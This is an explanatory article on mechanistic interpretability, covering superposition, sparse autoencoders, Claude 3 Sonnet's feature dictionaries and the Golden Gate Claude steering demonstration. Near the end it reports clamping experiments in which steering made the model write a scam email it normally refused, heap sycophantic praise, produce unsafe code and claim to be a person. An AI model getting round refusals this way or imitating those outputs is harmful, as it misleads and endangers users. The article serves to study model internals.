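# Feature steering in large language models and the prospects for reverse-engineering them completely

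## What it means to reverse-engineer a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by finding its internal parts and working out what they compute. Feature steering is one of its techniques. Researchers find a pattern inside the network that seems to represent a concept, hold it at a high or low value while the model runs, and see how the text changes. In the best-known case, in May 2024, the AI company Anthropic strengthened one such pattern in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user had asked. It is much harder to determine whether researchers can explain a whole model in terms of such patterns.

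Someone who reverse-engineers a device starts from the finished object and works back to its design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps for an engine, a piece of software and a neural network: taking it apart into simpler components, forming hypotheses about what the components do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the researchers divided the object into the wrong components.

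Language models have to be reverse-engineered because nobody designed their internal workings. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training produces them. Developers start with random values for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections inside the network. The model guesses the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right word becomes slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions the model writes fluently, but its developers have no blueprint showing how it does so.

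### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all modern language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the last token is "Barack".

The model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it learned for that token during training. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of this vector at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and does no processing itself.

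Each layer then adds to the residual stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a vector from the residual stream at every position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of those vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at "Barack". If the text mentioned an election three sentences earlier, attention can bring that information to the current position.

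The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, one for each hidden unit, or neuron. It passes these through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A further matrix turns the neurons' values back into a vector of the stream's length, and the MLP adds that vector to the stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with the names of the parts spelled out, the whole layer is one line:

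h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Some of a language model's computation is easy to interpret. A model with no layers, in which the embedding feeds directly into the unembedding, can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that larger transformers also contain this direct path, and that it helps predict pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that general rules of grammar would not. But most of a model's computation passes through many heads and neurons in many layers.

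### Why the weights are not an explanation

Researchers with access to a model can read every weight and record every activation, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. No neuroscientist has comparable access to a brain. Yet, as Quanta Magazine points out, weights and activations alone are of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a model's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from human-readable source code. Someone with the compiled file can run the complete program but cannot see what any location in memory stands for. To find out, they have to work out the variables and then the steps that use them.

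Larger networks are harder to reverse-engineer, but even small ones are difficult. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for attempts to understand models completely. One of the tasks these networks perform is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

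Researchers also cannot count on a network to solve a problem as a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum used to add hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if the total exceeded twelve. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised this method only after the fact, and a search for the human method would have found nothing.

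### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious place to start looking for the variables. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect training to align concepts with individual neurons. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically.

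In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found some neurons that responded to curves at a particular angle and others that responded to dogs' heads. They also found a neuron, 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and concluded that it was not detecting something cats and cars have in common. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. They undermine attempts to understand a network one connection at a time, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 links between concepts.

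Language models looked harder to interpret. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and then checked how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts only 5,203 neurons, under 2%, whose descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. A low score can result from a bad description as well as from a neuron with no simple meaning, so the figure reflects the tools of the time as much as it reflects GPT-2.

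*Zoom In* described a single unit in one layer of InceptionV1 that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over several units that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

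In this context, a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. It may involve many neurons. When several features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these slightly overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

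A two-dimensional example is enough to show the trade-off. It has three feature directions, each of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, passed through a ReLU. The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5.

| Active features (each at strength 1) | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
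| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the overlap causes no error, because the interference is negative and the ReLU clips it to zero. When two are active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the information is lost.

How well this scheme works depends on how often features coincide. If each is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, the average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004. Giving A and B an axis each and always guessing the average for C produces an error of about 0.048, twelve times as much. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25 for dropping C. Overlap therefore causes little error when features are sparse, meaning rarely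 active, and most concepts that a language model might track are absent from most text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements without help. They trained a small network to squeeze a list of n feature values x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W holds one direction per feature and b is an adjustable offset. One experiment had 20 features of varying importance and 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and ignored the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were always active. As the features became active less often, it also stored others, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in other shapes. With five equally important features and two dimensions, the feature directions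 formed a regular pentagon.

This proves that superposition can arise in a trained network, but not that it accounts for 4e:55 or for GPT-2, and Elhage and colleagues left open how far their result carries over to real models. Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, which is what researchers observe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example of polysemanticity without superposition, in which a network multiplies x by y using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Varying the inputs one at a time would show that each neuron responds to both, although the network has only two features to store and enough room for them. Researchers including Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now dispute the superposition hypothesis. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its original evidence. By then the hypothesis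 had already led much of the field to stop interpreting individual neurons and look for hidden directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders, the method behind the Golden Gate feature.

### Three things people mean by understanding a model

Claims about "understanding" a model run together at least three aims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The most modest form of reverse-engineering is to find a concept that the model represents. This succeeds if some direction or neuron responds to the concept and little else, and the rest of the network uses it. The curve detectors in *Zoom In* illustrate how much work this takes. Olah and colleagues generated images to excite a neuron as much as possible, and got curves. They checked which photographs excited it, tested it with artificial curves, and rotated images to see whether a neighbouring detector took over at the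 expected angle. They then worked out from the incoming weights how the neuron detects curves, and confirmed that later neurons for circles and spirals drew on it. Finally, they set the weights by hand and closely reproduced its behaviour. They still could not rule out that the neuron also responds to some other, rare stimulus.

Much work falls well short of that standard. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, shows only that the information is present, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations. Steering also shows that pushing on a direction changes what the model does. It doesn't show how the model normally uses that direction or whether it stores the same concept elsewhere. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers with strong evidence that a concept was in one part of a model have still been able to change the model's knowledge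 of it by editing another part.

Explaining a behaviour is a bigger job, because it requires finding the circuit, the set of connected components that together carry out the computation, and explaining how each step leads to the next. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights, so the natural test of an explanation is to make such a prediction and then edit the weights. For example, someone who has correctly explained the car detector should be able to predict how its response will change if they cut the connections from the wheel units.

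In language models, such forecasts can fail because when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function. Models also use different procedures for what look like variations of the same task, so a correct explanation of one prompt may not cover the next. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats moving from explaining a specific example to reasoning about the model more broadly as a separate unsolved problem. It attributes part of the difficulty to overlapping features, which will appear to have connections that serve no useful function.

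Full reverse-engineering means accounting for all of a model's parts and their interactions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. A very long list of features would not meet that goal unless the entire computation broke down into interpretable features, with nothing important left over. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* spells out and questions this assumption. One would also need to know how the features affect each other.

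Success at this level has to mean predicting what a network will do. The definition in Sharkey and colleagues also allows for practical goals, such as better control, but its demanding version requires using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. Those include inputs unlike any the researchers studied, for which a safety case would most need predictions.

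Jacob Hilton of ARC has proposed a way to measure this. The usual way to estimate a model's average error is to run it on many examples and take the mean. Someone who understood the mechanism should be able to estimate it from the weights alone. As an intermediate target, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) suggests that this estimate be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. An explanation that is merely plausible is unlikely to pass this test, which can be surprisingly difficult even for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters. *AlgZoo* suggests that models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone fully understands one with billions, and that the field is not close.

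## How sparse autoencoders found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

If a model stores its concepts as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing what they stand for or how many there are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler neural network trained on the activations of the model under study. It learns a large set of features, called a dictionary, and approximates each activation using only a few of them. The idea comes from vision research. Anthropic used SAEs to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate feature.

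### The algorithm step by step

Researchers first choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run the model on a large body of text and save the activation there at each token as a vector, x. They don't have to label the text or decide which concepts to look for.

The SAE then encodes x. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ and an offset bᵢ, and its activation is

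fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The dot product measures how far x points along the encoder vector. If the offset is negative, the ReLU sets weak positive values to zero as well as negative ones. A dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers, but for any one token nearly all the feature values should be zero.

To decode, the SAE uses a second vector for each feature, dᵢ. This is the direction that researchers normally mean when they talk about the feature. The SAE multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results, along with a fixed offset b:

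x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vector x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x, and whatever it gets wrong is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets in small steps so as to reduce a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, minimised the average of this one:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The rest of the loss is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature. Researchers set λ to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The penalty also multiplies each feature's activation by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its decoder vector. Without this factor, the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

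The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. The directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose that only A is active, at strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). With λ = 0.4 and the decoder offset at zero, these are some of the ways to describe x:

| Values for A, B, C | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
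|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |

The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three values by 1 doesn't change the rebuilt activation. The values "3, 1, 1" therefore rebuild it as accurately as the true answer, "2, 0, 0", and so do infinitely many others. The penalty rules out these alternatives because they use more features than necessary.

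An encoder can easily compute the description with the lowest loss. If its vectors equal the three directions, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. An offset of −0.2 turns these into 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and the ReLU leaves 1.8, 0 and 0. The SAE has identified the right feature but underestimated its strength. This underestimation is called shrinkage. It is a known side effect of the L1 penalty, and Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their results.

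### TopK and JumpReLU

Shrinkage happens because the L1 penalty increases with the strength of features, while researchers want to limit the number of active ones. That number, called L0, is hard to train on directly because a tiny change to an activation usually leaves it the same, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by fixing the number of active features in advance. Its TopK autoencoder, developed at OpenAI, keeps the k largest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. In the example, with k = 1 and no offset, the reading of 2 stays at 2. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated its context.

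JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold θ, which the SAE learns during training. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes out the function, which amounts to this:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

An ordinary ReLU can remove a stray reading of 0.1 only if the offset lowers every reading for that feature, which is how 2 became 1.8. With a threshold of 0.2, JumpReLU turns 0.1 into 0 and leaves 2 unchanged. The loss then penalizes L0 directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, made this trainable with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate slope where the true function jumps. Their SAEs reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B more accurately than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

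Both papers came out shortly after the Claude 3 Sonnet work, which used the L1 penalty. Anthropic's researchers then tested TopK, along with Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. They reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research series, that both methods were significantly better than L1 at combining accuracy with sparsity, and that the two performed about equally well.

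### First results on small models

Two groups showed in 2023 that SAEs could find interpretable features in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Training an SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

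They scored each feature by how well GPT-4's description of it predicted its activations, much as OpenAI had scored the neurons of GPT-2. The SAE's features scored higher on average than individual coordinates, random directions and directions from older statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and almost gone in the last one. Individual scores varied a lot. The first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

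Some features were very specific. One responded only to apostrophes, and when Cunningham and colleagues removed it from the residual stream, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token. This makes sense if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". Two other features responded to apostrophes in different contexts, such as "don't" and "we'll".

They also tested whether they could use features to find the cause of a behaviour. Pythia-410M can complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The researchers ran a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded the features, and copied some of their values into the run on the original sentence. They needed fewer changes to shift the model's predictions towards the Vanessa version than when they used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

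In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic examined an even simpler model in more detail, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

The team preferred SAEs to more powerful dictionary learning algorithms partly because SAEs could handle billions of samples. It also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract information the model itself couldn't use. An SAE's encoder does roughly what one MLP layer does, so if it can separate two features, the model plausibly can too.

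The most thorough test concerned a feature for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% where the activation was strong and 25% where it was barely above zero. The feature missed some Arabic tokens, including the prefix meaning "the", but another Arabic feature was active on those. No single neuron matched the feature, and the one that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

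Bricken and colleagues had several reasons to think the model uses the features their SAE found. This needed checking because an SAE is trained only on activations, which could contain patterns from the text that the model doesn't use. Switching the Arabic feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. A second transformer, trained on the same data from different random starting values, had a nearly identical feature (correlation 0.91). When they shuffled the original model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, it found features for single tokens and others they could not interpret.

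These were hand-picked cases, so one of the researchers also rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the examples that activate them most. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron represented. The rater was an author of the paper and the sample covered only 162 features and neurons, but small errors of judgement could not explain such a wide gap.

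When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. They warned against reading these figures as the share of the layer they understood, because they expected each further gain to require more and more features.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

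Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. A one-layer transformer captures only shallow patterns in text, and many of its features do little more than predict common nouns in a certain kind of document. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model in a family that Anthropic was selling at the time. They used the version that customers were using, which had already been trained as a chat assistant.

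Anthropic's researchers trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. This took less compute than training on the MLP's neurons, because the residual stream is a shorter vector. They also suspected that large models spread some features over several layers, whose outputs come together in the residual stream. Finally, they expected to find the most interesting abstract concepts in the middle of the model, between the early layers that process the input and the late ones that prepare the output.

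The computation needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of computation, researchers can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. The team tried many combinations at smaller scales to find the one with the lowest loss for each amount of computation. That loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each doubling of computation reduced it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends, known as scaling laws, to choose how long to train the largest dictionary and to narrow down the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

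The scaling laws only show how to get a low loss, which is useful only if it goes with interpretable features. Templeton and colleagues found that it generally did, but they had no independent standard to check this against. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a low loss would not go with interpretable features. An infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation, so it could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature without explaining anything.

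The three dictionaries came out as follows. A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Still in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest, this is less than one in 100,000 of its features. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% as reconstruction error.

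The largest dictionary therefore has closer to 12 million working features than 34 million. Dead features waste computation, but researchers can apparently prevent most of them by changing the training procedure. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead. They started each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, and added a loss term that trains dead features to account for some of the reconstruction error. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their experiments.

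### Testing what the Golden Gate Bridge feature means

An SAE produces numbered features without names. Researchers guess what each one represents by looking at the text that activates it, and must then test the guess. For example, feature 34M/31164353 (number 31,164,353 in the 34M dictionary) was most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues first asked whether the bridge is reliably present when the feature is active. They took about 1,000 passages that activated the feature to different degrees and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the label fitted each one, from 0 (irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (a clean description of the activating text). The passages that activated the feature most strongly almost all referred to the bridge. Those that activated it more weakly included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and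 monuments elsewhere.

The weaker matches may occur because the model uses low activations to represent related ideas or uncertainty, because the SAE separated the features imperfectly, or because the label is slightly wrong. The team considered weak activations less important because strong ones affect the model's output more. Still, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature's strong activations much better than its weak ones.

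Testing whether the feature is always active when the bridge comes up is harder, because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the bridge. As a basic check, the team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed the English words, so the feature could not simply be detecting those. In every example, it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

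The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the SAE was trained only on text. To filter out features that respond to images in general, the team discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge. Since the SAE could not have learned the connection from its training data, this is good evidence that the model itself represents the bridge in a similar way in words and pictures.

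Other features overlap with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features also included separate features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The features closest in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature were for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. Larger dictionaries divide subjects more finely. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary.

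### Features for code errors and addition

A landmark is an easy concept to test. To test a more abstract one, the team used computer code, where correctness can be defined exactly. Feature 1M/1013764 became active when a short Python function contained the misspelt variable "rihgt". The researchers then ruled out simpler explanations one by one.

The feature responded to the same typing error in three programming languages, Python, C and Scheme, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions. It also responded to division by zero and to a function call with an invalid argument. The texts that activated it most included attempts to write to forbidden memory and programs that exited with an error. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them. They also showed, by clamping the feature, that it affects what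 the model writes.

Another feature, 1M/697189, responded to the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on a function named "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding its inputs, but not when "bar" multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding. Nothing at that spot in the text indicates addition, so the model must have worked out what the function does.

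To see whether features contribute to ordinary answers, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and switched off the active features one at a time. The five that did most to favour "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These were hard to spot from activation alone, as the Lakers feature ranked only 70th and the California feature 97th. When the researchers instead prompted the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. They described this example as somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method found nothing interesting on some other prompts.

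To compare features with neurons less selectively, Templeton and colleagues drew 100 of each at random. Claude 3 Opus described each one and then predicted its activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. For 82% of the features the team checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features were not just copies of neurons. These results support the claim that features in a large model are typically easier to interpret than neurons. They don't show how many of the 12 million features have a label as accurate as "Golden Gate Bridge", and the dictionaries also lacked features for many things the model had learned.

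### Features related to safety

With millions of features, the researchers could not read through the list to find the ones that matter for safety. They usually wrote a prompt about a subject and looked at which features were most active. Many of these turned out to reflect punctuation or grammar. To remove them, the researchers used several prompts on the same subject and kept only the features that were active on all of them and inactive on contrasting prompts. This turned up dozens of features, of which these are some:

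| Subject | What the features respond to |
|---|---|
| Software security | Vulnerabilities in code; discussion of backdoors; phishing attacks |
| Bias and hatred | Gender imbalances in professions; racist claims about crime; slurs |
| Sycophancy | Fawning praise; sarcastic praise; expressions of empathy |
| Deception | People misleading others; secrecy; biding time and hiding strength; treacherous turns |
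| Power | Desire to seize power; plots to take over the world; manipulation |
| Crime and weapons | Scam emails; making illegal drugs; biological and nuclear weapons |
| Artificial intelligence | AI that improves itself; AI that escapes human control; AI that becomes conscious |

Several features respond to both an abstract idea and concrete instances of it. The vulnerability feature responds to insecure code and to pictures of people getting past security measures. The backdoor feature responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Templeton and colleagues saw this as encouraging for safety work, because an SAE trained on general discussion of a danger might also detect specific cases of it.

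"Scaling Monosemanticity" repeatedly warns against reading too much into its list of features related to deception and other dangerous behavior. A model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. Claude 3 Sonnet learned from a huge amount of text, including stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and it would be surprising if it had no features for them. The passages that most activate these features are often mundane. Those for "treacherous turns" include complaints about websites that bring in advertising once they dominate their market, and those for "biding time" include film dialogue about revenge.

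Knowing when such a feature is active in the model's own conversations would be more informative. The team began by asking Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", and discarding features that were also active when the question was about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and people who reply "I'm fine" without meaning it.

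Templeton and colleagues did not take this as evidence that the model is conscious or has malicious goals. A feature for dangerous AI might be active because the model is about to write that its developers trained it to be harmless, and a feature for emotions might be active because the model is about to write that it has none.

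## How turning up one feature produced Golden Gate Claude

A feature can respond reliably to a subject and still have no effect on what the model writes. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change its value and watch the output. Templeton and colleagues did this by clamping, which means holding one feature at a chosen value whatever the input. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

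### The clamping formula

At each token, the researchers took the residual stream x in the middle layer and ran the SAE on it. This splits x into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error:

x = x̂ + error

They then changed one feature's value from f to c, rebuilt x̂ with the new value, and added the same error back. Everything else cancels out, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − f)d

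where d is the feature's decoder direction. The later layers continue from x′ as they normally would from x.

The earlier example with three features in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. The SAE rebuilt x = (2, 0) as (1.8, 0) using only feature A, so the error is (0.2, 0). Feature B is inactive, and its direction is (−0.5, 0.87). If researchers clamp it at 10, the reconstruction becomes (−3.2, 8.7), and adding the error gives (−3, 8.7). The formula gives the same result in one step: (2, 0) + (10 − 0) × (−0.5, 0.87).

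If B is already active at 4 on the next token, clamping it at 10 adds only 6d, which keeps the feature at a constant level. Adding 10d everywhere would push B to 14, so its level would still vary with the text.

Keeping the error was important because it made up a substantial part of the activations. If the researchers had dropped it, the model might have behaved differently for reasons unrelated to the feature. With the error included, setting c equal to f leaves the activations unchanged.

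In the example, the clamp also has a side effect. It lowers the reading for A from 2 to −3, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the information about A is lost. Features in a real model usually overlap much less than these three, but a large enough clamp can still mask other features.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position, so the change affected how the model processed the user's question as well as how it generated the answer. They measured strength in multiples of the highest activation observed for that feature in the SAE's training data. If a feature's maximum were 2, a clamp at 10 would be 5×. They typically tried values between −10× and 10×. At about ±100×, the model usually broke down and could repeat one token indefinitely.

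Interesting results typically required clamping a feature to a value outside its normal range. The team suspected this was because a feature is usually active together with several related ones, and the clamp changes only that feature. Negative values are always outside the normal range because the SAE's encoder never produces them. They push the activation in the direction opposite to the feature's.

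### The public demonstration

When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet ordinarily answered that it was an AI model and had none. Anthropic reported that with the bridge feature amplified, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

In the same week of May 2024, Anthropic put a version of the model with this feature turned up on its public website for 24 hours. Users could open it by clicking a bridge logo. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had changed only the model's activations, without telling it to play a part or training it on new data.

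The bridge also turned up in answers to questions that had nothing to do with travel or San Francisco. Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A recipe he was given for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination".

Another user, riceissa (2024), posted a whole conversation in *golden gate claude, round 1*. The model denied being obsessed with the bridge and denied having mentioned it in its first message, although that message began by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. It then agreed to a game in which it would not mention the bridge or San Francisco for ten responses. It lost every round, apologised and tried again. In one reply it offered the colour orange and the churning fog as hints that it was nowhere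 near San Francisco. The model could still follow the conversation and restate the rule, but it could not obey it, and its explanations of its own behaviour were wrong.

UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* describes a playful experiment in which Claude 3 Opus diagnosed Golden Gate Claude from its answers, as if it were a patient with dementia. The symptoms it listed included constantly returning to one subject and holding false beliefs, while grammar and fluency remained intact. Some users thought the clamp was too strong. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, which collects reactions to Anthropic's work, quotes one user who complained that the model was misreading questions and who wanted a slider to adjust the clamp's value.

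### Clamping other features

The bridge was the most entertaining example, but the paper also reports experiments on more abstract features. These are some of them, from Templeton and colleagues:

| Feature | Strength | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | A question that would not normally lead to bridges | A mention of a bridge |
| Code errors | 3× | A correct function for adding two numbers | An invented error message |
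| Code errors | −5× | The same function with a misspelt variable | The output the correct function would have given |
| Addition | 5× | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | The answer 3 |
| Unsafe code | 5× | A C program to complete | Code that copies text into a space one byte too small |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | A user's claim to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" | Lavish praise for the user's genius |
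| Scam emails | 10× | A request for an email asking for money | A scam email, where the model normally refused |
| AI assistant | −2× | "Who are you?" | A claim to be a person |

The code results are the most informative. Steering the error feature could add an error where there was none or hide one that was there. When the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, clamping the feature to a negative value led the model to rewrite the function without the typo, although this depended on the exact wording of the prompt. With the addition feature clamped, the model not only produced a wrong number but also explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

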